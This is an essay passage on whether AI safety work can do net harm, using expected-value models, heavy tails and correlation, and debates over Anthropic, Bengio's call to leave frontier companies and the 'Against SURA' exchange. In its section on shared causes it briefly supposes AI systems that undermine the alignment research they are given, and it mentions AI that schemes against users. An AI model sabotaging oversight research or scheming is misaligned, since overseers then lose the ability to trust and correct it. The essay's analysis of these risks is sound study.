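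This matters to anyone who funds *capacity-building*, meaning courses, fellowships, conferences and other efforts to bring people into the field. Asya Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away more than $150 million in 2025, argues for it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She begins by arguing that a person who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled their own impact. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked in the field or seemed likely to join it, 60% named something her team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the sample may be skewed, since some respondents came through the funded organisations. Even taken at face value, the survey shows only that these programmes change careers. If the people recruited go on to do harm, recruitment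 multiplies that harm in the same way.

A commenter on the post argued that capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date" if the three companies count as results of it, but said it wasn't clear that they should. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the conclusion plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly has to count benefits just as broadly, including a public record of people who took the danger seriously long before it was fashionable and whom others now consult about it. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration. Bergal agreed, and doubted that the world would have gained much time without the movement. She thinks it would be facing the same risks with less understanding and less time for useful preparation.

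Habryka's rule is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has measured the delay the world would otherwise have had or the value of the warnings. Bergal's other point is more useful to a funder. So much money and talent now go into AI for ordinary commercial reasons that one more programme can hardly speed it up as much as the early foundings did. The record of the past fifteen years may therefore overstate *L* for a grant made today. Habryka still expects programmes to do harm if they mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful AI, and to do good if they put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on.

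Adding equal numbers of safety and capabilities researchers is a net gain only if an extra safety researcher does more good than an extra capabilities researcher does harm. One commenter imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a training programme that adds 500 to each group. The commenter considered this a clear gain because the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But if the good and harm per extra researcher were equal, the programme would achieve nothing on balance, despite the better ratio.

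A respondent from MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps only ten, and reported that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. At that ratio, the programme would do net harm only if each capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as each safety researcher did good. The conclusion that it does net good depends mostly on the guess about offsetting, which came from someone with a stake in the answer. Another participant objected that alignment methods which work only on today's models may mainly help companies build the next ones. If so, people who develop such methods should be counted as capabilities researchers. An estimate based on typical alumni also doesn't account for the possibility that one of them might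 found the next frontier company.

### What the baseline risk allows

The size of the possible harm also depends on how much danger there already is. If the probability of catastrophe without the work is *r*, the work can lower it by at most *r* or raise it by at most 1 − *r*. When he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI within three years at 15%, and stressed that this was a subjective belief and not the output of a model. If that figure is right, work that affects only this risk could lower it by at most 15 percentage points over that period, but could raise it by as many as 85. If the risk is instead 85%, the work could lower it by up to 85 points and raise it by at most 15.

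One job comes nowhere near these limits, so they barely constrain its *G* and *L*. Working out when the baseline matters requires an assumption about what happens between the limits. As an invented illustration, suppose that the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped *logistic* curve as safety efforts get better or worse. The curve is flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. Equal steps in effort along it are equal steps in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Moving up by 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and moving down by 1 divides them by the same number.

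Now take a project that is equally likely to move the log-odds up or down by 1.

| Chance of success without the project | If it helps | If it does harm | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Expected change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.1% | 76.8% | 6.1 | 13.2 | −3.6 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 13.2 | 6.1 | +3.6 |

The project and its chance of net benefit are the same in every row. For someone who starts at a 90% chance of success, an improvement can add little, while a setback leads down the steep part of the curve, so they would need a 68% chance of net benefit to break even. Someone who starts at 10% has little to lose and needs only a 32% chance.

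This helps explain why pessimists about AI accept high-variance plans, which might help a lot or backfire badly. An optimist who calls such a plan reckless may agree with a pessimist about everything the plan would do and disagree only about how things will go without it. Comparing their estimates of the chance of net benefit won't reveal this, since both may say 50%.

The asymmetry shrinks quickly as the steps get smaller. From 90%, a project that moves the log-odds up or down by 0.1 gains 0.86 points or loses 0.94, so it needs a 52% chance of net benefit to break even. Making the step a tenth as large cuts the expected loss to a hundredth, or 0.036 points. One researcher's job presumably moves the log-odds by far less than 0.1, so the shape of the curve hardly matters, and any large difference between *G* and *L* has to come from the kinds of harm described above. Founding a frontier company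 or halting development worldwide might be a much bigger step. A move of 3 from the same starting point would gain 9.4 points or lose 59.1, and the project would need an 86% chance of net benefit to break even.

The curve is only one possible assumption, as is the idea that a project pushes equally hard in both directions. The limits depend on treating catastrophe as a single outcome that either happens or doesn't. Schmied lists ways safety work might lead to something worse than the catastrophe it prevents, such as a takeover by people who use AI to rule, or suffering among AI systems. If such outcomes are possible, the loss can exceed 1 − *r*, even for someone who already thinks catastrophe is very likely.

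## When rare extreme outcomes decide the average

If one graduate of a safety training programme founds a frontier AI company, that person may account for most of the programme's net effect, good or bad. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if rare extreme outcomes carry a large share of the average. Wealth has a heavy tail because one billionaire in a crowd of a thousand may own more than everyone else combined, whereas the tallest person in the crowd adds almost nothing to its average height. When the effects of a piece of work have a heavy tail, its expected value can change from positive to negative while its probability of net benefit stays almost the same.

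### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a heavy tail is the *Pareto distribution*, which has a minimum size, *m*, and gives an outcome larger than *v* a probability of (*m*/*v*)^α. Outcomes above 200 are a quarter as likely as outcomes above 100 if α is 2, and half as likely if α is 1, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is α*m*/(α − 1), but it exists only if α is above 1, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes.

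The formula for the mean also gives the share of the total that the largest outcomes hold. The top fraction *x* of outcomes starts at the size *h* for which (*m*/*h*)^α = *x*, so *h*/*m* = *x*^(−1/α). Outcomes above *h* again follow a Pareto distribution with the same α, but with *h* as the minimum, so their mean is *h*/*m* times the overall mean. Their share of the total is *x* multiplied by *h*/*m*:

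Share of the top fraction *x* = *x*^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 1.16 the exponent is about 0.138, and 0.2 to that power is 0.80, so the top 20% hold 80% of the total, as with Pareto's landowners. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) apply the 80/20 rule again within the top 20%, then within the top 20% of that group, and so on, and find that the top 1% hold about 53% of the total.

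| α | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 1.9 |
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 4.0 |
| 1.05 | 93% | 80% | 10.9 |

Sorting the outcomes into bands shows why there is no mean when α is 1 or less. If the minimum is 1, the bands can be 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. When α is exactly 1, outcomes in each band are twice as large as in the band before and half as likely, so every band adds the same amount to the average, about 0.69. The bands never end, so the sum grows without limit. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the last. When α is 1.16, each band adds about 10% less than the last, so the sum settles, but only after many doublings.

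### A 1% chance that changes the sign

All the outcomes in a Pareto distribution are positive, so work whose effects followed one would have a 100% chance of net benefit for any value of α. Even when harm is possible, the tail barely affects the chance of net benefit. Two invented projects, each with a single extreme outcome, show this.

| Project | Ordinary outcomes | Extreme outcome | Chance of net benefit | Expected value |
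|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% at +1, 39% at −1 | 1% at −100 | 60% | −0.79 |
| B | 40% at +1, 59% at −1 | 1% at +100 | 41% | +0.81 |

If A's disaster were only a −1, A would still have a 60% chance of net benefit, but its expected value would be +0.20. The disaster raises A's average loss from 1 to about 3.5, which raises the chance of net benefit A needs to break even from 50% to 78%. B's rare success raises its average gain to about 3.4, so B needs only a 23% chance of net benefit to break even.

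A's expected value turns negative once the probability of the disaster passes about 0.2%. Two advisers might agree that A is 60% likely to do good and differ only on the probability of the disaster, which one puts at 1% and the other at 0.1%. The first should then advise against the project and the second in favour of it.

### Evidence from philanthropy and research

Nobody has a list of AI safety projects with their measured effects on existential risk, so the evidence for heavy tails comes from other fields. The best-known figures come from global health. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Ord (2013) took estimates for 108 health interventions in developing countries from a large reference work. They were measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each roughly one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The estimates ranged from 0.02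 to 300 DALYs prevented per $1,000, a 15,000-fold difference, with a median of 5. If every intervention received equal funding, the top 20% would produce 80% of the benefit. Ord cautions that the real differences may be smaller than estimated, but even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, a 150-fold gap would remain.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours looked for the same pattern in British public health, American social policy, schooling in poor countries, ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions and other areas (*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, 2023). In most of the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions were 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Some of these figures rest on very few cases. The data on schooling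 in poor countries cover 41 interventions, so the top 2.5% is a single one. British schooling is an exception, with a mean of 3.9 extra months of learning per £100 and a median of 3.75.

Part of the measured spread is luck. 80,000 Hours compares it to a lottery in which 1,000 people buy tickets and one wins. The tickets were all worth the same before the draw, even though their values differ enormously afterwards. A funder trying to pick the best project can't use differences that only show up later. But *V*, the uncertain result of one project, can still have a heavy tail, just as the result of one lottery ticket has a very heavy tail.

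Errors in the estimates are a better reason for doubt, because they make a distribution look more spread out than it is. *Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law* fits a Pareto distribution to 93 health interventions from a newer edition of Ord's source and gets an α of 1.11, which would give the top 1% about 63% of the total. Its simulations suggest that the true α is about 1.15 if the estimates are typically off by 50%, but 1.8 if they are off by 100%. At 1.8, the top 1% would hold 13% of the total. The data also fit a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. This distribution has a thinner tail and always has a finite mean, but samples of this size seldom contain enough extreme cases to distinguish it from a Pareto distribution.

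Research papers are closer to what most safety researchers produce. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found that the average paper has 6.5 citations and the median paper has 2, while the top 1% of papers, about ten, have 27% of all citations. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports that ten papers received 75% of the citations at a leading computer architecture conference in 2017. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) explains that the skew grows with time because researchers soon forget most papers and keep citing a shrinking few. But citations measure how far a paper's influence reaches, not whether that influence is good, since people will cite a method that speeds up dangerous AI as readily as one that makes AI safer.

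Funds that help poor people by investing in new ideas come closer to measuring benefit. Duflo and Kremer (2023), two economists who helped to set up such a fund in the US government, analysed the 41 innovations it supported in its first two years. By 2019, five of them had produced $281 million in social benefits, 17 times the cost of the whole portfolio. Global Innovation Fund's *GIF Social Rate of Return* similarly compares the benefits of five fast-growing investments with the costs of all 38. Both analyses present their results as minimums because they leave out any good the other investments did. The results are minimums only if those other investments did no harm on balance. That's a fair assumption for reading glasses and water-treatment dispensers, which the American fund supported, but a funder of AI safety can't take it for granted.

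### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky described an approach he called *hits-based giving*. He suspected that in philanthropy, as in venture capital, a few enormous successes make up for many failures. If so, a funder who wants to do as much good as possible should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail. In his simplified example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

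His historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that the list might reflect survivorship bias, because people forget the failures, but answered that the philanthropists on it did not come from a huge field of candidates.

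Karnofsky also said that a hits-based funder should not insist on a high probability of success. A funder can usually justify a high probability only with strong evidence, which mostly exists for ideas that other people have already explored and funded. Requiring a high probability would therefore rule out many of the best opportunities.

This is a good argument for accepting a low chance of benefit, but a much weaker one for accepting a high chance of harm, because the failures in Karnofsky's example cost only money. If they had also killed people, the risky grant's expected value would fall to zero at an average of about 556 deaths per failure. Karnofsky noted that he had chosen his historical examples for the size of their impact, not for whether it was good, and he advised funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do.

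The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still takes this approach. In *Hits-Based Giving*, it acknowledges that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a bad outcome, and it looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. Its successes include early support for David Baker, whose work on protein design won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The disappointments it lists are grants that achieved less than hoped, such as research on gene drives against malaria that has yet to save lives. None of them made anything worse. That may well be representative of failures in fields like malaria research, but a similar list for AI safety could leave out the most important failures.

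### Whether harms have a heavy tail too

A grantmaker at a fund for reducing long-term risks once publicly discussed whether its grants might speed up AI more than they made it safer. The grantmaker guessed that the fund avoided this better than most donors, but added that the average for individual donors "is driven by the long left tail". Harm is on the left of a graph of *V*, so this means that a few donors have done enough damage to pull down the average. The grantmaker worried that one unexpectedly bad grant could likewise cancel all the good from the fund's other grants. This was only an impression, and the grantmaker admitted that the fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants.

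80,000 Hours describes a database of about 370 American social policy programmes, of which about 70, or 19%, left people worse off. Among the harmful programmes, the median ratio of benefit to cost was −0.8, the mean was −8, and the worst 2.5% averaged −140. The other programmes had a median of 5 and a mean of 22. Putting these figures into *pG* − *qL* gives 0.81 × 22 − 0.19 × 8, or about +16, so the field as a whole does good even though its harms also have a heavy tail. But the worst 2.5% of 70 is only about two programmes, too few to show how far that tail extends.

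Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that most reasons to expect a heavy tail of benefits are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harms. For example, the effect of a charitable project is usually the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it affects each of them, and products of many independent factors tend to have heavy tails. If the project is harmful, the same factors multiply the harm. They add that anyone who pursues a large goal may displace someone more competent who would have achieved it, in which case the loss is as large as the success would have been.

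A class of projects can do net harm even if almost every project in it does good. Reading a list of typical projects will not reveal this. Suppose that the size of a project's effect follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, and that the 1% of projects with the largest effects are 40% likely to do good, while the other 99% are 60% likely to. The overall chance of net benefit is 59.8%, but the expected value is slightly negative because the largest 1% account for 53% of the total size. The most important probability in this example is that of a project doing good if its effect turns out to be enormous.

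The left tail may be shorter than the right, because people stop harm when they notice it and copy and expand what works. This probably holds for a school programme that can be tested in a trial. It is much less reassuring for AI safety, where harm may go unnoticed for years and some of the harmful work is profitable. A commenter on Kokotajlo and Oprea's article gave the leading AI companies as an example of the left tail, and another replied that the same people might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with less of a safety culture. Both could be right, since the reply is about what would have happened otherwise, and a very large effect could be good or bad.

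### Bounded and unbounded measures

Disasters have some of the heaviest tails on record. In Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), 96% of the conflicts with more than 10,000 victims fall below the average for such conflicts. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), Pareto distributions fitted to the death tolls of major earthquakes and pandemics have no finite mean. A death toll cannot exceed the world's population, so the real mean must be finite. One standard remedy is to cut the distribution off at a maximum.

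A similar maximum applies to AI safety work if *V* is the change in the probability of catastrophe. The baseline risk limits that change in both directions, so *V* always has a mean, but rare outcomes can still dominate the mean. If a Pareto distribution with α = 1 is cut off at a thousand times the minimum, its mean is about 6.9 times the minimum. With a cut-off at a million times the minimum, the mean is 13.8 times the minimum and the top 1% of outcomes hold two thirds of the total. The median is about twice the minimum in both cases. A job has a similar million-fold range if it will most likely change the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point but could conceivably change it by a whole point.

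Some people would rather measure *V* by the value of the future. If extinction is worth nothing and survival is worth a fixed amount, this doesn't change which projects do good or which do the most good, because reducing the risk by one percentage point is always worth 1% of that amount.

A project can lower the risk of extinction and still reduce the expected value of the future if some futures are much better or worse than others. Imagine a project that lowers extinction risk by one percentage point, where 0.9 points of that probability go to a good future worth +1 and 0.1 points to a lasting tyranny worth −20. If extinction is worth 0, the project changes the expected value of the future by 0.009 − 0.020 = −0.011. Judging the project only by extinction risk assumes that all the ways of surviving are equally good, or that the project doesn't affect which one happens.

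The value of the future may also have no upper limit. It depends on how long civilisation lasts, how many people ever live and how well their lives go, and none of these has an obvious maximum. If someone's credences about that value have a tail with α at or below 1, the expected value is infinite. If the possible harms have such a tail too, *pG* − *qL* becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so we can't even say whether it is positive or negative. The chance of net benefit is still well defined in this case.

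Physical limits on resources presumably cap the value of the future. A cap would make the mean finite, but as with the cut-off Pareto distributions, the mean would then depend heavily on where the cap is, which nobody knows. Expected value calculations can easily end up depending on tiny chances of astronomical value, and whether those chances should determine a decision is a question about expected value as a decision rule.

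### What a short record can show

A funder who has made 20 grants like Project A, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, has an 82% chance of having seen no disasters. The grants will then probably look like a modest success, because without disasters they average about +0.21 each, even though the expected value of each grant is −0.79.

The funder learns very little from those 20 grants. Suppose it initially thought the chance of disaster per grant was equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The probability of 20 grants without a disaster is 82% in the first case and 98% in the second, so the funder should lower the probability it assigns to the 1% figure only from 50% to about 45%. The expected value of the next grant would still be negative, at about −0.30. If the chance of disaster were 1%, it would take about 300 grants for the probability of seeing no disasters to fall below 5%.

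If each of a hits-based funder's grants has a 1% chance of being a hit, twenty grants will usually all fail, so it would be unfair to criticize the strategy for those failures alone. But the failures don't support the strategy either, and a funder can excuse almost any record by saying it is still waiting for a hit.

Even very large samples can understate how much of the total comes from the largest outcomes. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, in which the top 1% account for 66% of the total. The measured share averaged only 41% in samples of 1,000 and 61% in samples of 100 million, because most samples miss the very largest outcomes. Sample averages tend to be too low for the same reason. Taleb estimates in his book on fat tails that the true mean number of victims in large conflicts is three to four times the mean in the historical record.

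Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the shape of the tail first and using it to calculate the largest outcomes' share of the total, instead of measuring that share directly in the sample. An AI safety funder has too few extreme cases to estimate the shape, but can still study how an extreme outcome would come about. For a training programme, that might mean finding out how many graduates try to start AI companies, what they would have done otherwise and who invests in them. Those facts are much more direct evidence about the chance of another frontier company than a run of graduates who did well in ordinary jobs.

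## How correlated effects change the picture

Another frontier AI company would put pressure on every other developer, making many safety projects more or less useful at the same time. Its effects would therefore extend far beyond the record of the training programme its founder attended. Quantities that tend to rise and fall together are *correlated*. Within one project, the direction of the effect can be correlated with its size. The effects of separate projects can also be correlated with each other, as can the decisions of people who reason alike.

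### Direction and size

Suppose a company gives a model extra safety training, and nobody knows how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, the model would have been fairly safe anyway, and the training does 2 units of good. If alignment is hard, the training hides the warning signs without removing the danger. The company then releases a model it would otherwise have held back, and the training does 10 units of harm. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance of net benefit is 50% and the expected value is 1 − 5 = −4 units.

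Let *S* be the direction of the effect, +1 for good and −1 for harm, and let |*V*| be its size, so that *V* = *S* × |*V*|. *E* stands for the average over the possible outcomes. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive if they tend to be high together. The product of *S* and |*V*| is *V* itself, so:

*E*[*V*] = *E*[*S*] × *E*[|*V*|] + Cov(*S*, |*V*|)

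In the example, the average direction is 0, the average size is 6 and the covariance is −4. At exactly even odds the average direction is always 0, so the expected value equals the covariance.

The covariance can also outweigh fairly good odds. If the chance of the easy case rises to 60%, the average direction is +0.2 and the average size is 5.2. Multiplying them gives a gain of about 1.0, but adding the covariance of about −3.8 brings the expected value to −2.8.

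If the effect cannot be zero, the covariance equals 2*pq*(*G* − *L*), so it is negative whenever the average loss is larger than the average gain. The identity therefore adds no information beyond *G* and *L*. It is useful because few people can estimate *G* and *L*, while many have a view on the related question of whether the work does harm in the same circumstances where it matters most.

Several writers' verdicts on Anthropic depend on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company is great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If they are much harder than that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, LessWrong user CA23 (2026) describes the company's plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pausing to do alignment research, and then gambling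 on using a far stronger AI for one decisive intervention. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, but grants that it might be the best strategy if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.

Even if alignment is very hard, Anthropic's net effect may be close to zero rather than hugely negative, because catastrophe might come with or without the company. False assurance does great harm only in a middle case, where the methods fail but the world would have waited if nobody had vouched for them. Suppose the safety training has a 50% chance of doing 2 units of good, a 40% chance of making no difference because catastrophe would come anyway, and a 10% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is zero. Someone who fears false assurance therefore needs to estimate the probability of the middle case, not the probability that alignment is hard.

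The covariance can also be positive. Research on supervising AI systems much more capable than people might do 2 units of harm if alignment turns out to be easy, by using up talent and slightly speeding up development, but 10 units of good if alignment is hard. At even odds, its expected value is +4 and its chance of net benefit is 50%, the same chance as the safety training.

### A thousand projects

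Suppose a field has 1,000 projects, each with a 55% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 45% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. Each project has an expected value of +0.1, so the expected total is +100. Correlation between the projects' effects doesn't change the expected total, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, but it greatly changes the chance that the total is positive.

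If the correlation between any two projects is ρ, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is 1,000 × 0.99 × (1 + 999ρ). The 0.99 is the variance of one project. Even a small ρ matters because each project is correlated with 999 others.

| Correlation between any two projects | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the total is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
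| 0 | +100 | 31 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | +100 | 104 | 83% |
| 0.1 | +100 | 316 | 62% |
| 1 | +100 | 995 | 55% |

Most of the good and bad luck cancels out if the projects are independent, but if they all succeed or fail together, the field has the same 55% chance of doing good as a single project. At a correlation of 0.1, the total varies as much, relative to its average, as the total of ten independent projects. Expanding the field hardly helps, since 10,000 projects with the same correlation would still have a 62% chance of doing good overall.

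The two middle rows assume that the total follows a bell curve, which it may not. Suppose instead that every project's chance of doing good depends on the same yes-or-no question. There is a 40% chance that the answer is yes, in which case each project is 70% likely to do good. If the answer is no, each is only 45% likely to. Each project is still 55% likely to do good overall, and the expected total is still +100. But the total will almost certainly be about +400 if the answer is yes and about −100 if it is no, so the field is 60% likely to do harm even though each project is more likely than not to do good.

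Without a view on correlation, a person can't infer that the field is probably good from the claim that most safety projects probably are, or the reverse. If AI safety work consisted of 1,000 independent projects of equal size, each would need only a 50.4% chance of doing good to give the field the 60% chance that Schmied guessed. Anyone who gives the field 60% and a typical project much more than 50.4% must believe that the projects' outcomes share causes, or that a few projects are far larger than the rest.

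A risk-neutral funder can ignore correlation when adding up expected values, but not when learning from experience. If a hundred grants went well because of the same fact about the world, their success is closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Correlation also lets the funder learn about all of the projects at once. In the yes-or-no example, finding out that the answer is no would justify stopping all 1,000 projects, which would avoid an expected loss of 100 units.

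### What safety projects have in common

Many projects share the side effect of speeding up AI. If faster progress is bad, they all do some harm, but if the overhang argument is right, much of that harm disappears. Even work that doesn't improve products can have this effect. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that argues against joining frontier companies, gives the example of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers who understood networks deeply could also make them more efficient. The post adds that every frontier company aims to build AI that improves itself, and that research which doesn't serve this aim has trouble surviving there. To the extent that this is true, projects at these companies will share the side effect even if their methods are quite different.

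Another shared cause is the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith sums up the best plan he knows of as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that alignment doesn't require large, rapid scientific advances, and he doesn't think people can count on that. Otherwise, AI systems weaker than superintelligence would have to do much of the research. He warns that their work may be faulty and hard to check, and that the systems may actively undermine the research. If many safety teams used similar AI systems, a single hidden fault could spoil every team's work.

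Many projects also assume that methods which work on today's models will work on stronger ones. An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, explains that they might not, because current techniques depend on people supervising the model, and people can't reliably supervise a system that is better than they are at the task. The post was still optimistic, because it treated this as a problem that researchers could study scientifically as models improved. But if human supervision fails at some level of model ability, RLHF and everything built on it will become less reliable at about the same time.

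Extra time is more valuable if alignment is hard or if present methods will soon stop working, so speeding up AI probably does more harm in worlds where safety methods fail. A project that relies on a weak method and speeds up AI is therefore likely to do both kinds of harm together.

A shared employer can be another common cause. Carlsmith worries that so many safety-minded people work at Anthropic that one serious mistake by the company could waste or reverse the efforts of hundreds of them. He counts this concentration among the arguments that Anthropic might be net negative, and he also sees it as a reason to distrust the exercise of imagining the world without the company. He joined anyway, partly because he thinks his kind of work has notably better prospects there and partly because having many colleagues with similar concerns is useful.

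Concentration can also make people's judgements less independent. An Anthropic employee who commented on Carlsmith's post said that holding shares in the company barely affected their decisions, partly because other staff had already set aside far larger sums for similar charitable purposes. The employee therefore already had "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" to want Anthropic to succeed. They thought that social and professional surroundings, such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco, distorted people's views much more. If so, agreement among colleagues that their work is probably net positive is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements would be.

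### Choices that go together

People who reason alike from the same facts tend to make the same choices, which can matter even if they never speak to each other. Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, a person counts only what their own act causes. Carlsmith mentions more elaborate approaches in which the person also considers what their choice implies about the choices of similar people, or considers which policy they would have chosen in advance, knowing less about their own position.

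The two ways of counting can give opposite answers. Suppose a team has 100 safety researchers, each of whom does 2 units of good. The team also gives the company a good reputation, which does 300 units of harm and lasts unless nearly everybody leaves.

| How many leave | Good from research | Harm from reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| One | 198 | 300 | −102 |
| Fifty | 100 | 300 | −200 |
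| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who treats the other 99 researchers' choices as fixed should stay, because leaving loses 2 units of good and gains nothing. Each job on the team is net positive, even though the team as a whole is net negative. If all 100 will decide the same way, they should leave. A researcher who counts correlated choices and expects to leave either alone or with everyone else needs only about a 2% chance of everyone leaving to justify it. But an equal chance that only half the team would leave removes this reason to leave, because that gives the worst result in the table.

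Conversely, a group can be net positive even when the next person to join it is not. The first fifty safety researchers at a company may do a great deal of good, while the five-hundredth mainly deprives a nonprofit or a government of someone it needed. Carlsmith has this worry about talent, so he wants safety-minded people to think hard about what one more of them would add at Anthropic compared with other places.

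He doesn't settle whether correlated choice makes it wrong to work at a harmful institution. He thinks some people he knows, whose work he admires, are right to do so, but this is an intuition about those particular people, and strangers can't use it to tell whether they belong to the same group.

Carlsmith compares the race between companies to build superintelligence to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better for itself by racing, whatever the other side does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped. Someone who follows the policy they want everyone to follow would stop. But Carlsmith points out that some developers say they would carry on regardless. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic's stopping would be no evidence of what they will do. One could ask what those developers would choose if they had better values, but he finds this a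 less natural way to reason.

His reply works against the developers he describes, but it leaves out companies that try to build superintelligence because they think someone else will build it anyway. Carlsmith himself thinks this is the only viable justification for trying. These companies are all making the same argument about one another, so their choices could well be correlated. If they all stopped, other developers would continue, and the value of stopping would depend on how far behind those developers were. Carlsmith does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or to publishing its alignment research, but he wishes he were more confident that the company would do so.

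### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Bengio wrote a letter to a whole group at once, the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, telling them that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave the frontier companies. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

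Bengio rejects the claim that one country or company must develop advanced AI first because only it can be trusted. He thinks the evidence shows that none of them is ready to build AI safely. Besides giving advice, he is recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that won't scheme against its users. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His argument doesn't depend on anyone choosing LawZero.

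He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, as saying that people stay because they are resigned to the race happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. In the example of the 100 researchers, such a person takes what the other 99 do as given. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team before Coxon's announcement, describes the same dilemma. His former colleagues believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

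Replacement weakens the case for leaving, even if everyone leaves together. Suppose all 100 researchers leave and the company hires 100 others who each do 1 unit of good. If the newcomers preserve the company's reputation, the total falls from −100 to −200. If outsiders notice the change and stop trusting the company, the total rises to +100. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the public hears about the departure and understands the reason. There is some evidence that departures influence people this way. Benton says Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own decision more fully, and Bengio then used Coxon's words in his letter.

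Three weeks after Bengio's letter, Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argued against a broader position that he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under this position, safety-minded employees should quit whatever their role, and companies and countries should stop even if they expect others to continue. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. If that fails, he wants Plan C to be available, in which the safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others allowed. They would spend that time on alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence, and release the result just before the others caught up.

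Plan C is dangerous, as Alexander says, and it requires the safety-minded companies to be ahead and to have good alignment teams. He complains that people are giving up this fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of a pause, or none. This is a serious objection to emptying the safety teams. It applies only partly to Bengio, because Alexander is criticizing people who have no plan for a race that continues, and Bengio wants people to work on safer AI elsewhere in the meantime. The fallback may also be worth less than Alexander hopes, since CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use.

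Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that much of humanity's chance of survival may lie in worlds without a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that a full exodus would damage Plan C. But he thinks it is unclear whether a few more departures would help or harm it, and that reasonable versions of the campaign probably help even Plan C. Similarly, he thinks the advice to work for a pause while preparing for its failure is right for the world as a whole, but that an individual or a group might do better to specialise in one of the two. Dividing the work this way also makes people's efforts less dependent on a single shared cause.

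Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on other grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He applies a test he learned from Alexander's earlier essays, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. Under Plan C, people who believe they are the good side should build dangerous AI quickly, before the bad side does. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same plan followed by people who openly want their own country to dominate, since they also believe they are the good side.

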